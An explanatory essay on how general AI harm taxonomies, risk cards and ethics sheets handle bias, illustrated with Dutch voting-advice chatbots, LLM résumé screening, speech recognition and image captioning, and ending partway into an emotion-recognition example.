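# Assessing AI harms task by task, and what general harm taxonomies miss about bias

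## Harms, biases and the general taxonomies that classify them

A general harm taxonomy classifies the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) can do across many systems and uses, with categories such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. In a task-level or application-level assessment, the assessor starts with one kind of work, or one product used by particular people, and works out who could be harmed and under what conditions. Developers, auditors and regulators use both approaches, and much of the difficulty is in moving from one to the other.

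Voting advice is a convenient application to start with because people already use chatbots for it and several groups have measured the results. A voter describes their views and asks which party to support, or asks when and how to register. The chatbot may give a wrong date or name a party whose programme does not fit those views. The voter may also disclose political opinions to a company that does not need them. A party that the chatbot hardly ever recommends, its candidates and its supporters are among those with most to lose, even though they never use the chatbot.

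Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting aids by comparing four well-known ones with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that help voters choose a party. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release, *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reported that the PVV "hoovered up" right-leaning preferences (30%) and GroenLinks-PvdA the left-leaning ones (25%). The University of Amsterdam (2025) noted that four other parties, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, were practically invisible even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

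Chatbots make a different kind of error when asked how to vote. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue's article for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reported on a study of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group carried out for a nonprofit. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district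 that were later than the real ones. Both companies disputed parts of the findings.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk, which people run together in everyday speech. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as bleach or a model's tendency to produce false statements. *Harm* is the damage that results when a hazard takes effect on someone, such as a chemical burn from spilled bleach, or a vote lost because a chatbot gave a registration deadline that was a week too late. *Risk* combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be.

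Someone who tests a model on its own can find the hazard but can't assess the risk, because both parts of the risk depend on what people do with the output. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of a false statement, which may be a high risk when a user wants political information and perhaps a low one in creative writing. A voter who asks for a registration deadline means to act on the answer, probably has no other date to compare it with, and cannot repair the mistake once the deadline has passed. A novelist who asks the same model for a story about an election wants an invented date. The model may produce false statements just as often in the story, or far more often, but almost none of them can hurt anyone, though a story can contain a damaging falsehood about a real person.

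The midterm figures show how much hazard, risk and harm can differ in practice. The 13.9% measures how often the hazard appeared. The 5.9% is a first step towards measuring risk, since the researchers had to judge which errors could harm a voter. Neither figure measures actual harm, which would require finding voters who read such an answer, believed it and lost their vote, and comparing them with voters who looked the date up elsewhere.

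Writers on AI do not use these meanings consistently. Even Derczynski and colleagues, who class model behaviours as hazards, call false information a harm in the passage about politics and fiction. The taxonomies below mix the words more freely, so a reader who moves between them has to check whether each entry describes a source of damage or the damage itself.

### Task, application and bias

A *task* is a kind of work that people use AI to automate, such as translation, emotion recognition or turning speech into text. An *application*, or use case, is a task that a particular system carries out for particular users and a stated purpose. For example, dictating messages on a phone and producing the written record of a court hearing are two applications of turning speech into text.

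The same defect can have very different consequences in two applications of the same task. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) cites research on speech recognition that found average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. This means that for every 100 words spoken, the software got wrong, left out or wrongly inserted about 35 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. When people dictate on a phone, the gap means that Black speakers retype more or change their accent to suit the software. In a courtroom, the errors go into a document that a judge may rely on.

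A *bias* is a systematic tilt in a system's output that the purpose of the task does not justify. A chatbot that recommended parties at random would be useless as a voting aid, but it would not be biased, because its output would have no tilt. A spam filter has a strong tilt against messages that promise lottery winnings, but this is not a bias, because users want the filter to block them. The Dutch chatbots were biased because they repeatedly favoured the same two parties over others whose positions fitted the voter better. This mismatch is needed to show bias, since a high count for two parties could also mean that many voters held views close to theirs.

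That definition does not mention social groups, though most people have them in mind when they speak of bias in AI. The gap in word error rates concerns a social group, while the Dutch tilt concerns political parties. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) caution in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that "bias" has one meaning in classical statistics and another in studies of technology and society. Many arguments about whether a system "is biased" come from this double usage.

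### How general taxonomies are built and what they contain

Researchers build a general taxonomy by gathering descriptions of harm from a body of material, grouping similar ones, naming the groups, and revising the scheme until new descriptions fit easily. The source material differs between taxonomies and strongly influences which harms each one includes.

Shelby and colleagues searched a large index of computing publications for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm", followed citations, and added items from organisations such as the AI Incident Database. After exclusions, they had 172 papers and frameworks. Two researchers independently noted how each one described harm. The team then sorted the descriptions three times, with advice from product managers, engineers, user researchers and ethicists, and identified five themes.

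*Representational harm* demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. One of the team's examples is a search engine that showed advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often beside names common among Black people than beside names common among white people. *Allocative harm* withholds resources or opportunities, as when a system wrongly denies people of colour a mortgage, a welfare benefit or a kidney transplant. *Quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works worse for some groups, as with the speech recognition gap. The team found strong agreement in the literature on how to define these three themes. The other two themes emerged from the sorting. *Interpersonal harm* damages relations between people or individual well-being, and includes online abuse, loss of agency and violations of privacy. *Social system harm* damages society, and includes misinformation, election interference,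 unemployment and pollution. The five themes divide into twenty sub-types.

This taxonomy classifies harms, which Shelby and colleagues define as adverse experiences in people's lives that result from deploying a system. They designed it for practitioners who know little about harms and need a manageable number of categories. They kept it general because taxonomies for a single domain, though they show well how context produces harm, transfer badly, and many systems are used in more than one domain. The same ranking algorithm may serve both a search engine and a social media feed. The drawback of this general approach is that it depends on academic literature. The team acknowledges that the literature it used reflects mainly Eurocentric worldviews, and that affected communities may describe their experience in terms that scholars have not adopted.

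Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, studied only language models. These models assign probabilities to sequences of words, and software generates text by drawing likely words from them one after another. The team published a report in 2021 and a shorter conference paper, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues), in 2022. They held workshops where researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee problems, then filled the gaps from academic literature, policy papers and news reports. They identified 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as the leaking of private data; misinformation harms; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The paper marks each risk as "observed" in language models or only "anticipated",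 a distinction that a review of published harms would have had less reason to make.

The longer report also gives a mechanism for each area. Discriminatory output arises because the model accurately reflects how people write, including the unjust parts. Misinformation arises because the model gives high probability to false statements, and the statistics of text are a poor guide to which statements are true. Malicious uses arise from people who intend harm. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a harm's origin can indicate a remedy. For example, a developer worried about leaks of private data might start by removing such data from the training text. They add that origin is an imperfect guide, and that later measures, such as limiting who may use the model, can also be worthwhile.

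Weidinger and colleagues classify risks from operating a language model before anyone has decided what to use it for. They exclude risks that depend on specific applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, and make an exception only for general conversational agents. They wrote for researchers, for organisations that develop language models and for public debate. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which communities a model will affect when it has no product or user group yet, and that developers have to assess discrimination again once a concrete application exists.

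By 2024 there were so many lists of this kind that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to combine them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks into one database, which the team keeps updating. The first version held about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The fourth and current version, from December 2025, holds 1,725 from 74 documents. The team built the database partly because frameworks used the same terms differently. For example, "privacy" in one framework means that a model should not leak its training data, and in another that citizens should be free from government surveillance.

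The team classifies every entry twice where the source gives enough detail. A causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy has seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
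6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The first six domains follow the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, in the same order. The seventh covers matters such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own, lack of robustness, and risks from many AI systems interacting. The domains are divided into 24 subdomains. The researchers started with an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the collected risks into it, and changed it wherever a risk did not fit.

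Pooling the frameworks showed how partial each one is. On average, a framework touched on 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. That is a good argument for a shared checklist, and Slattery and colleagues recommend using the repository as one. They suggest that developers can go through the subdomains at a design review, auditors can organise an audit around the domains, regulators can use the entries to make vague words like "harm" more specific, and researchers can look for gaps.

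Each entry in the repository comes from an existing framework. Of the classified risks, 62% concern the period after deployment and 13% the period before, but these percentages measure what authors have focused on rather than when damage occurs. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, so by the definitions above the database lists hazards and harms but does not assess risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative separately maintains a survey of expert opinion on severity and a tracker of reported incidents. The repository also leaves out frameworks for a single sector, a single category of risk or a very specific tool, and its creators advise users with a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, to consider a taxonomy made for that field. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category as they would.

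Taxonomies can also be built from incidents. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) criticise existing taxonomies for catering mostly to practitioners and governments and leaving the public poorly informed. Their working group of more than 25 volunteers drew on a public record of over 1,500 incidents and issues, as well as earlier taxonomies, to produce nine categories and 69 sub-categories. Members tested the scheme by labelling cases separately, comparing the labels and rewriting definitions where they disagreed. Starting from incidents ties the categories to things that have happened to people, but harms that nobody noticed or reported are less likely to shape them. Abercrombie and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to report.

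A wrong registration deadline fits easily into three of these schemes: under information harms for Shelby and colleagues, misinformation harms for Weidinger and colleagues, and "false or misleading information" in the MIT repository. General taxonomies are good for this kind of agreement, which lets an auditor in one country and a developer in another see that they are discussing the same sort of problem.

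### Levels of documentation

Taxonomies classify harms in general, while datasheets and model cards accompany particular datasets and models. A datasheet records what the data contain and how the dataset's makers collected them. A model card records how developers trained and tested the model, its intended uses and its known limitations.

Derczynski and colleagues consider both taxonomies and model cards inadequate for assessing a single deployment. Taxonomies are too broad because many of their entries will not apply, and model cards are too narrow because knowledge about a risk stays in one model's card even though other models may share that risk. Other kinds of documents include ethics sheets, which cover a whole task, and risk cards, which cover a single risk.

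| Level | Document | What its writers record |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Datasheet | What the data contain and how people collected them |
| Model | Model card | Training, test results, intended uses, known limitations |
| Task | Ethics sheet | Ethical considerations that belong to a kind of work, whichever system does it |
| Single risk | Risk card | Who can come to harm, how, and under what conditions |
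| Use | Impact assessment | A stated use, the people it affects, and the harms and benefits expected |

In the Dutch case, the facts an assessor would want are spread across these levels. The makers of a training dataset are best placed to know how much of the text discusses each party. A model's developers can measure how often it gives false answers to political questions. The level of use includes the fact that a voter will ask the model to choose among Dutch parties a week before polling day, when Kieskompas and StemWijzer are easily available online.

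## What a general category leaves out when it is applied to one use

Two assessors can agree that a wrong registration deadline is misinformation and still not know what to do about it. Knowing what to do is harder still for unfair discrimination, which nearly all general taxonomies include in some form. Abercrombie and colleagues define it as unfair or inadequate treatment, or an arbitrary distinction, based on race, age, gender, disability, language or membership of another protected group. The definition fits software that screens job applicants, software that transcribes speech and software that captions photographs. But to test or repair any of them, a developer has to know how the system should behave, who is harmed when it doesn't, under what conditions, how badly, and which test would reveal the problem.

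### One label in three applications

A recruiter who hears that a screening system discriminates by race learns that some applicants do worse because of their race, but not which ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model real American job postings and pairs of invented candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview, separately for each candidate.

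GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a change between generations, but the results do show that "racial discrimination" can describe two screeners that harm opposite groups. A developer who assumed that a newer model favoured white applicants, and adjusted it in favour of Black applicants, could make its bias worse.

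Whether a given gap in selection rates counts as unfair can depend on how many candidates are accepted. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold that American employment law has made customary, under which an outcome is unfair if any group is selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If a screener accepts 90% of white-named candidates, a gap of 2.12 percentage points means that it accepts Black-named candidates at about 98% of that rate, well above the threshold. If it accepts only 10% of white-named candidates, the same gap means that it accepts Black-named candidates at about 79% of that rate, which is below the threshold.

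Chance also matters near a threshold. Two screeners may both average 85%, but the one whose results vary more will fall below 80% more often. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express the probability of a harmful outcome, and that 75% of results included no estimate of variability.

The rule that identical résumés should be treated identically does not cover everything, though it seems obviously correct. In a test reported in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A comparison between groups could miss this penalty, which matters if an employer removes names from some applications or rejects everyone below a fixed score. A test of names also leaves out some groups that the label covers. In June 2026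 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same age, so their results do not address older workers' claims.

For speech recognition, the label means that the software works worse for some speakers. The gap in word error rates between Black and white speakers measures this, but a word error rate counts every word equally. In a court record, a missing "um" probably changes nothing, but a missing "not" can reverse a witness's testimony, and the person harmed may be a defendant who never spoke.

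Even the correct output depends on the application. A person who stutters presumably wants the software to leave repeated sounds out of a text message, but a court may want them in a verbatim record. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, list people who stutter among the groups that AI bias research has largely overlooked. To find out how well the court software transcribes their speech, a tester would need recordings of them in courtroom conditions and a way to count the errors that change the meaning.

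Many captions can accurately describe the same image, so there is no single right answer to compare with the output. The harm captions cause is usually called representational harm, and it rarely involves losing a job or money. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) criticises earlier work for using the "underspecified lens of 'bias'" and measures five types of representational harm separately. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a companion work on image tagging, where software attaches single words to a picture, gives examples of suitable tests. A tester can add a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to a photograph and see whether the system now applies the tag "costume", which would be demeaning. The tester can also add an assistive device, such as a wheelchair, and see whether the tag "person" disappears, which would be erasure. A system could pass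 one of these tests and fail the other. In captions, erasure may also harm someone outside the photograph, such as a blind reader who depends on the text to know who is in it.

### How the information gets lost

Some categories are too broad to act on. Drawing on experience at the audit firm Eticas, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) object in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that a single "fairness" category hides several different audits. An auditor looking for unequal outcomes needs statistics and demographic data. To find demeaning portrayals, someone has to examine the content and consult the people portrayed. If a system's decisions feed back into its own data, bias may grow slowly, so the auditor has to monitor it over time. A company that orders "a fairness audit" may get only the statistical analysis. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly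 criticizes benchmarks for typically referring only to high-level categories, although researchers have identified hundreds of fine-grained harms.

Broad lists do protect assessors from overlooking a whole class of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues drew their taxonomy from audits of more than fifty systems, then compared it with the twelve risk areas that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists for generative AI. Seven areas had a direct counterpart in the taxonomy, four had a partial one, and intellectual property had none. The team considers copyright and patents outside what a system audit can measure. That may be right, but the comparison makes the gap visible, so a client knows to get that advice elsewhere. An assessor who starts with one application and works outwards has no comparable way to notice what is missing.

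Assessors working from a fixed list may also be tempted to put a harm in the nearest category, such as filing impersonation under fraud. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, gives sexual content as an example. A general taxonomy may treat it as exposure to hazardous content. For children, the category must also cover grooming, coercive role-play and sexualised images of minors, and the severity depends on the child's stage of development. An age filter can limit exposure, but it would not protect a child whose face someone has put into a fabricated image.

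The argument for accepting some poor fits is that nobody can count harms without shared categories. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, compared two public databases of AI incidents. Both showed a steep rise, but their totals differed substantially, probably because the organisers defined harm and collected reports differently. Analysts therefore cannot simply add the databases together, or tell whether a difference between them reflects a real difference in harm. However, shared categories do not make a total objective. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths, and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm, such as emotional distress, had occurred.

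Many harms belong in several categories at once. An applicant whom a screener rejects because of race may suffer discrimination and loss of dignity, which Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy places under human rights, and loss of opportunity, which it places under financial and business harms. An analyst who has to choose one category discards the rest, and two analysts may choose differently. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority, using a risk prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and drove many into debt. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, so the false accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families. Recording only the debts or only the discrimination would leave out part of the harm.

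Both taxonomies allow several labels for one incident, which largely solves this problem. Multiple labels are even useful, because researchers interested in debt and researchers interested in discrimination will both find the Dutch case. However, analysts can no longer treat the number of labels as the number of incidents.

The affected party is easier to leave out. The label "discrimination" does not show whether the affected applicants had Black names, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, or white names, as with later models, and a label such as "harmful content" can suggest that the victim is whoever saw the content. The taxonomy in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* therefore separates harms to an individual from harms that reach children who never used the system, such as those depicted in synthetic media. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge a related danger they call normalisation, in which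 classifying an event by comparison with others can make it seem minor even if it devastated the small group it affected.

Recording more about each victim takes time, which a general taxonomy can free up. Abercrombie and colleagues' working group spent hundreds of hours on its taxonomy, which included making more than 1,000 annotations of only 39 incidents. A charity or a small company could not repeat that work for each product it uses or investigates, but it can adopt the finished categories and spend its time finding out who was harmed.

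General categories may also omit the chain of events that leads to harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) describes how the testing organisation ETS looked for cheating in an English test that immigrants to Britain took for their visas. ETS used voice recognition software to check whether the same person had spoken in several candidates' recordings. This is a different task from transcription, though a database could list both as "speech technology". The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but the reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

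If an entry recorded only a faulty algorithm and a loss of rights, investigators would look for the problem in the software. Hoffmann classes the case as a failure of human oversight and thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too readily. If so, more accurate software would have helped, but so would a manager who questioned whether 97% of candidates could be suspects.

Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately leave causes out of their taxonomy so that it can cover any technology and context, and because assigning causes would require more interpretation. That is reasonable when most of the information comes from news reports, which seldom explain how a system worked. Hoffmann's results also depended on pooling incidents under one general framework. Analysts had used the framework to classify more than 200 incidents, from which Hoffmann identified six routes to harm, including AI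 failures, deliberate misuse, failed oversight and the use of a working system in an unsuitable setting. A second, random set of 200 incidents served as a check. The data cannot establish how common each route is, because journalists report spectacular cases more often than dull ones.

### What researchers mean by "bias"

More detail is lost when a harm is called "bias". In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in software that processes written language. They searched the field's main archive, followed citations, and kept only papers on social bias. For each paper, they compared the harm the researchers said motivated their work with the harm their technique addressed.

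The papers' reasons for studying bias often did not match what they measured. Thirty papers, or 21%, cited allocative harms such as unfair rejection for a job, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many researchers measured stereotypes inside a language model and imagined the effect on hiring without testing it. About a third of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for studying bias, and often cited concerns about the system's performance instead. Papers on the same task also used "bias" in different senses. "Racial bias" could mean that software rated sentences differently when they contained African American names, which puts the people mentioned in the text at risk. It could also mean that software rated posts written in African American English as more offensive, which puts the people who wrote them at risk. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which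 behaviours are harmful, "in what ways, to whom, and why".

Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson found that few had done so. They searched ten years of publications from four leading venues for research on AI and language processing, screened 727 papers by hand, and analysed 189 in full. Of these, 155 (82%) did not define bias. Sixty-one gave examples instead, and the other 94 gave only a mathematical measure. Only three papers had definitions that explicitly followed Blodgett and colleagues' advice. The sample is incomplete because Ghosh and Wilson looked at only the first 250 search results for two of the venues, but the missing papers alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

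They also counted the groups that researchers studied. Many papers covered more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Kind of bias studied | Papers (of 189) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. Researchers often explained that datasets with gender labels already existed, and some expected their methods to carry over to other groups. Ghosh and Wilson doubt that the methods will carry over, and warn that a system can become fairer to women while remaining unfair to lower castes in India or to speakers of lesser-known dialects.

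Their review also excluded biases unrelated to identity, such as position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. Blodgett and colleagues likewise discarded papers that did not concern social bias. Both exclusions suit the reviews' purposes, but neither count measures how much work exists on biases unrelated to identity. In résumé ranking, position bias could make an applicant lose an interview merely because the recruiter uploaded that file last. A team that takes "check for bias" to mean "check gender and race" would not test for it.

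Researchers have good reason to keep studying the same few groups, because doing so lets them compare results. Gao and colleagues took their names from earlier experiments in which researchers had sent fictitious applications to real employers. They could then compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points with the 1.6-point gap that one such experiment found at 108 large American companies. They would have had no human figure for comparison if they had used a new list of names or a group that nobody had studied before.

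### Taxonomies built to be adapted or subdivided

Some designers try to keep the shared categories and recover the detail. Hoffmann and Frase wrote their framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for incident analysts, and intend each user to customise it. Four elements must be present: an entity that experiences harm; an event in which harm occurred, or an "issue" in which it could have; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as differential treatment or a violation of privacy.

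Users begin by studying their data and deciding what they want to learn from them. They define each element and add, merge or remove categories, writing down every change with examples of difficult cases. A vehicle depot, for instance, could add lost time as a tangible harm. An "Other" category covers harms that fit nowhere else. Users then test the result on real incidents and revise it.

CSET's own version, for the AI Incident Database, shows how much these choices matter. The team added a "near miss" level for tangible harm, but stopped separating actual from potential harm in intangible cases because the reports were too vague. It also defined AI to exclude fixed formulas, so it does not count a widely used equation for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. A hospital studying unfair treatment by algorithms would want that case,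 and could include it by choosing a broader definition. Because CSET documents its definition, an analyst who combines the hospital's data with CSET's can at least see why they differ.

This answers several of the objections. The framework requires users to identify the affected party and a causal link, though with much less detail than the account of the visa case, and it allows for multiple harms. Hoffmann and Frase originally left measures of severity and of how widely a harm spreads for later. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has since built on the framework by adding a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

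A framework for incidents can organise only the incidents someone has noticed. An applicant whom GPT-3.5-turbo rejected would not know that it had accepted an identical candidate with a different name. Gao and colleagues found the gap of 2.12 points only by running thousands of paired tests, and customising the framework's categories would not have led them to run those tests.

Eticas organises its taxonomy around how risks are tested. Version 3.0.0 divides 10 categories into 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories. Eticas splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. It also separates a risk from its "mechanisms", the ways in which the risk appears. It criticises other catalogues for listing biased datasets, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity among developers as if they were the same kind of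 thing.

The firm has published one subcategory on discrimination in full. *Disparate impact on protected groups* means that a system produces systematically different, typically worse, outcomes for people in those groups. It has four mechanisms:

- compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several protected groups
- design that excludes people with disabilities
- worse performance for some groups
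- uneven distribution of jobs, credit, services and other benefits

The subdivision helps with the three uses above. Résumé screening falls mainly under the distribution of benefits and speech recognition under worse performance. Demeaning captions belong in a separate sub-group for representational harm. The entry also has ten links to concepts in eight other frameworks, which should save an auditor some work when a regulator and a client use different vocabularies. The team rates nine of the links "close", one "broad" and none "exact". One of the close links leads to the European Union's ban on social scoring, which the team calls distinct from the general duty to address bias in high-risk systems, so a hiring auditor should not follow the links without checking them.

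The entry does not include a test or a threshold. It applies to all types of system and groups mechanisms that need different methods, such as those used to measure callbacks and transcription errors. Eticas attaches its tests to the mechanisms instead, and keeps most of them private. It has published the whole procedure for only one risk, the leaking of personal data. An older version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its prompt in 0% of trials without an example to imitate, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas gives such leaks its highest severity rating when the rate reaches 60%, or 30% if the model memorised the data in training, because the user is then unaware of the exposure. No such figures are public for disparate impact, so an employer cannot find out how large a gap in callbacks Eticas would call severe.

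Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that auditors who use the same identifiers can compare their findings at the level of concepts, even if their tests differ. That is true, and it helps show what an audit covered, but it would not help anyone decide whether a two-point gap in callbacks is worse than 16 extra transcription errors per hundred words. That decision requires knowing how losing an interview affects an applicant and what the court does with its transcripts. Eticas's own method places such knowledge outside the taxonomy, in sector annexes and the plan for each audit.

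## Ethics sheets: documenting a task before a system is built

Some of the knowledge missing from general taxonomies applies to every system built for a given task, so one document can serve everyone who builds such a system. For example, before collecting data or training a model to infer personality traits from what people say or write, a developer can ask whether the science of personality is sound enough to justify the attempt, which theory to adopt, and how someone could misuse the results. In *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021), Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada uses this example to argue that some ethical questions belong to the task itself, so every team working on it faces them.

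Mohammad proposes that researchers discuss these questions in an *ethics sheet*, an article that gathers the ethical considerations for one task from published research, much as a survey article gathers technical results. Developers would read it before building a system and might decide not to build it. The proposal includes a template of fifty considerations. A separate, much longer article, *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021), works through these considerations for software that detects emotions, mainly in written text.

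### Why datasheets and model cards are not enough

Mohammad values datasheets and model cards and wants researchers to keep writing them, but he sees four limits. First, the people who write a model card usually built the model, and they have reason to present it well because they want reviewers to accept their paper and colleagues to adopt their work. Second, they may fill the ethics section with stock phrases. Third, they write the card after the model exists, when it is too late to ask whether to build it. Fourth, a card covers one model, but a thorough account of a task's ethics requires wide reading and more space than a short section at the end of a technical paper.

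Tens of thousands of people take up AI research every year, and many have to publish within months to graduate or find a job. They have little time to look for ethical discussions scattered across conferences and journals. Because researchers in fields such as language processing already organise themselves by task, a few good ethics sheets could serve many of them.

An ethics sheet avoids the problems of timing and scope, but it may not avoid the conflict of interest. Mohammad expects that researchers already working on a task will often take the lead, because they know its intricacies. They have no single product to defend, but someone who has spent a career on emotion recognition probably wants the field to continue. Mohammad concedes that experienced researchers may have blind spots, and hopes that newcomers from psychology, linguistics and the social sciences will also write sheets.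 Writers can still use stock phrases, and fifty ready-made headings might encourage them to, although one of the fifty is a reminder not to use ethics documents for show.

### What goes into a sheet

A sheet opens with a preface in which its authors explain why and how they wrote it, what professional or personal experience they bring, and which version it is. This helps readers judge whose perspective they are getting. In the preface to the emotion sheet, Mohammad discloses a research interest in language and emotion, describes posting an early draft on a blog to collect comments, and claims no right to speak for the field.

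The next step is to set the scope, including the *modality*, or kind of input the software receives. Emotion recognition can use faces, voices, gait, skin conductance or text. Mohammad concentrates on text, and the choice matters because the evidence differs between modalities. There is little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal what people feel inside. A good deal of research examines what can be learned about the mind from language, although none of it shows that words reveal all or even most of a person's emotional state. A company that wanted to analyse faces could not rely on the sheet's discussion of text.

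An ethics sheet then defines the task, which is often several tasks under one name. Given a social media post by someone called Sara, software might estimate what Sara feels, what she is trying to convey, what a reader called Li thinks she feels, or what Li feels on reading it. It might also estimate Sara's attitude to a new phone. Mohammad warns that buyers often have one of these tasks in mind and wrongly assume that a ready-made product does it.

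The next section covers motivations and benefits, because people can't weigh a harm without knowing what they would give up by avoiding it. Uses of emotion recognition include research on loneliness and depression, analysis of customer reviews, and studies of how novels work. Mohammad lists these uses without endorsing them, and calls military, intelligence and educational uses especially controversial.

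Ethical considerations make up most of the sheet. The template arranges them by stage of development, with a fifth group for matters that arise at every stage.

| Group | Considerations | A question it raises for emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | 10 | Which theory of emotion should developers use? |
| Data | 13 | Should the majority decide which emotion a text expresses? |
| Method | 8 | How much of a person's history should the software take into account? |
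| Impact and evaluation | 10 | Is the software less accurate for some groups? |
| Privacy and social groups | 9 | Could a government use it to find dissidents? |

Some considerations are specific to the task or especially important in it. For example, developers of emotion recognition systems have to choose between theories of emotion, which developers of translation software never have to do. Other considerations, such as privacy, are common to many tasks but take a special form in emotion recognition. In many applications, protecting privacy mostly means protecting information that people have handed over. Emotion recognition can also produce private information that they never gave to anyone. One of Mohammad's examples is an insurer that analyses a customer's posts, infers a mental health condition and raises the premium, whether or not the inference is accurate. A developer who found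 only the word "privacy" on a general checklist might encrypt the posts without considering what the system could infer from them.

The template still reflects its origin in a single task. Item 14 is called "Norms of Emotions Expression", although the template is supposed to apply to any task. It also has no heading for the position bias that can affect résumé ranking. Mohammad tells authors to skip headings that do not apply and to add important considerations that the template lacks, but they have to think of those themselves.

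### Five decisions in emotion recognition

Suppose a railway company wants software to sort passenger complaints. Five of the sheet's fifty considerations show how reading it could change what the developers build.

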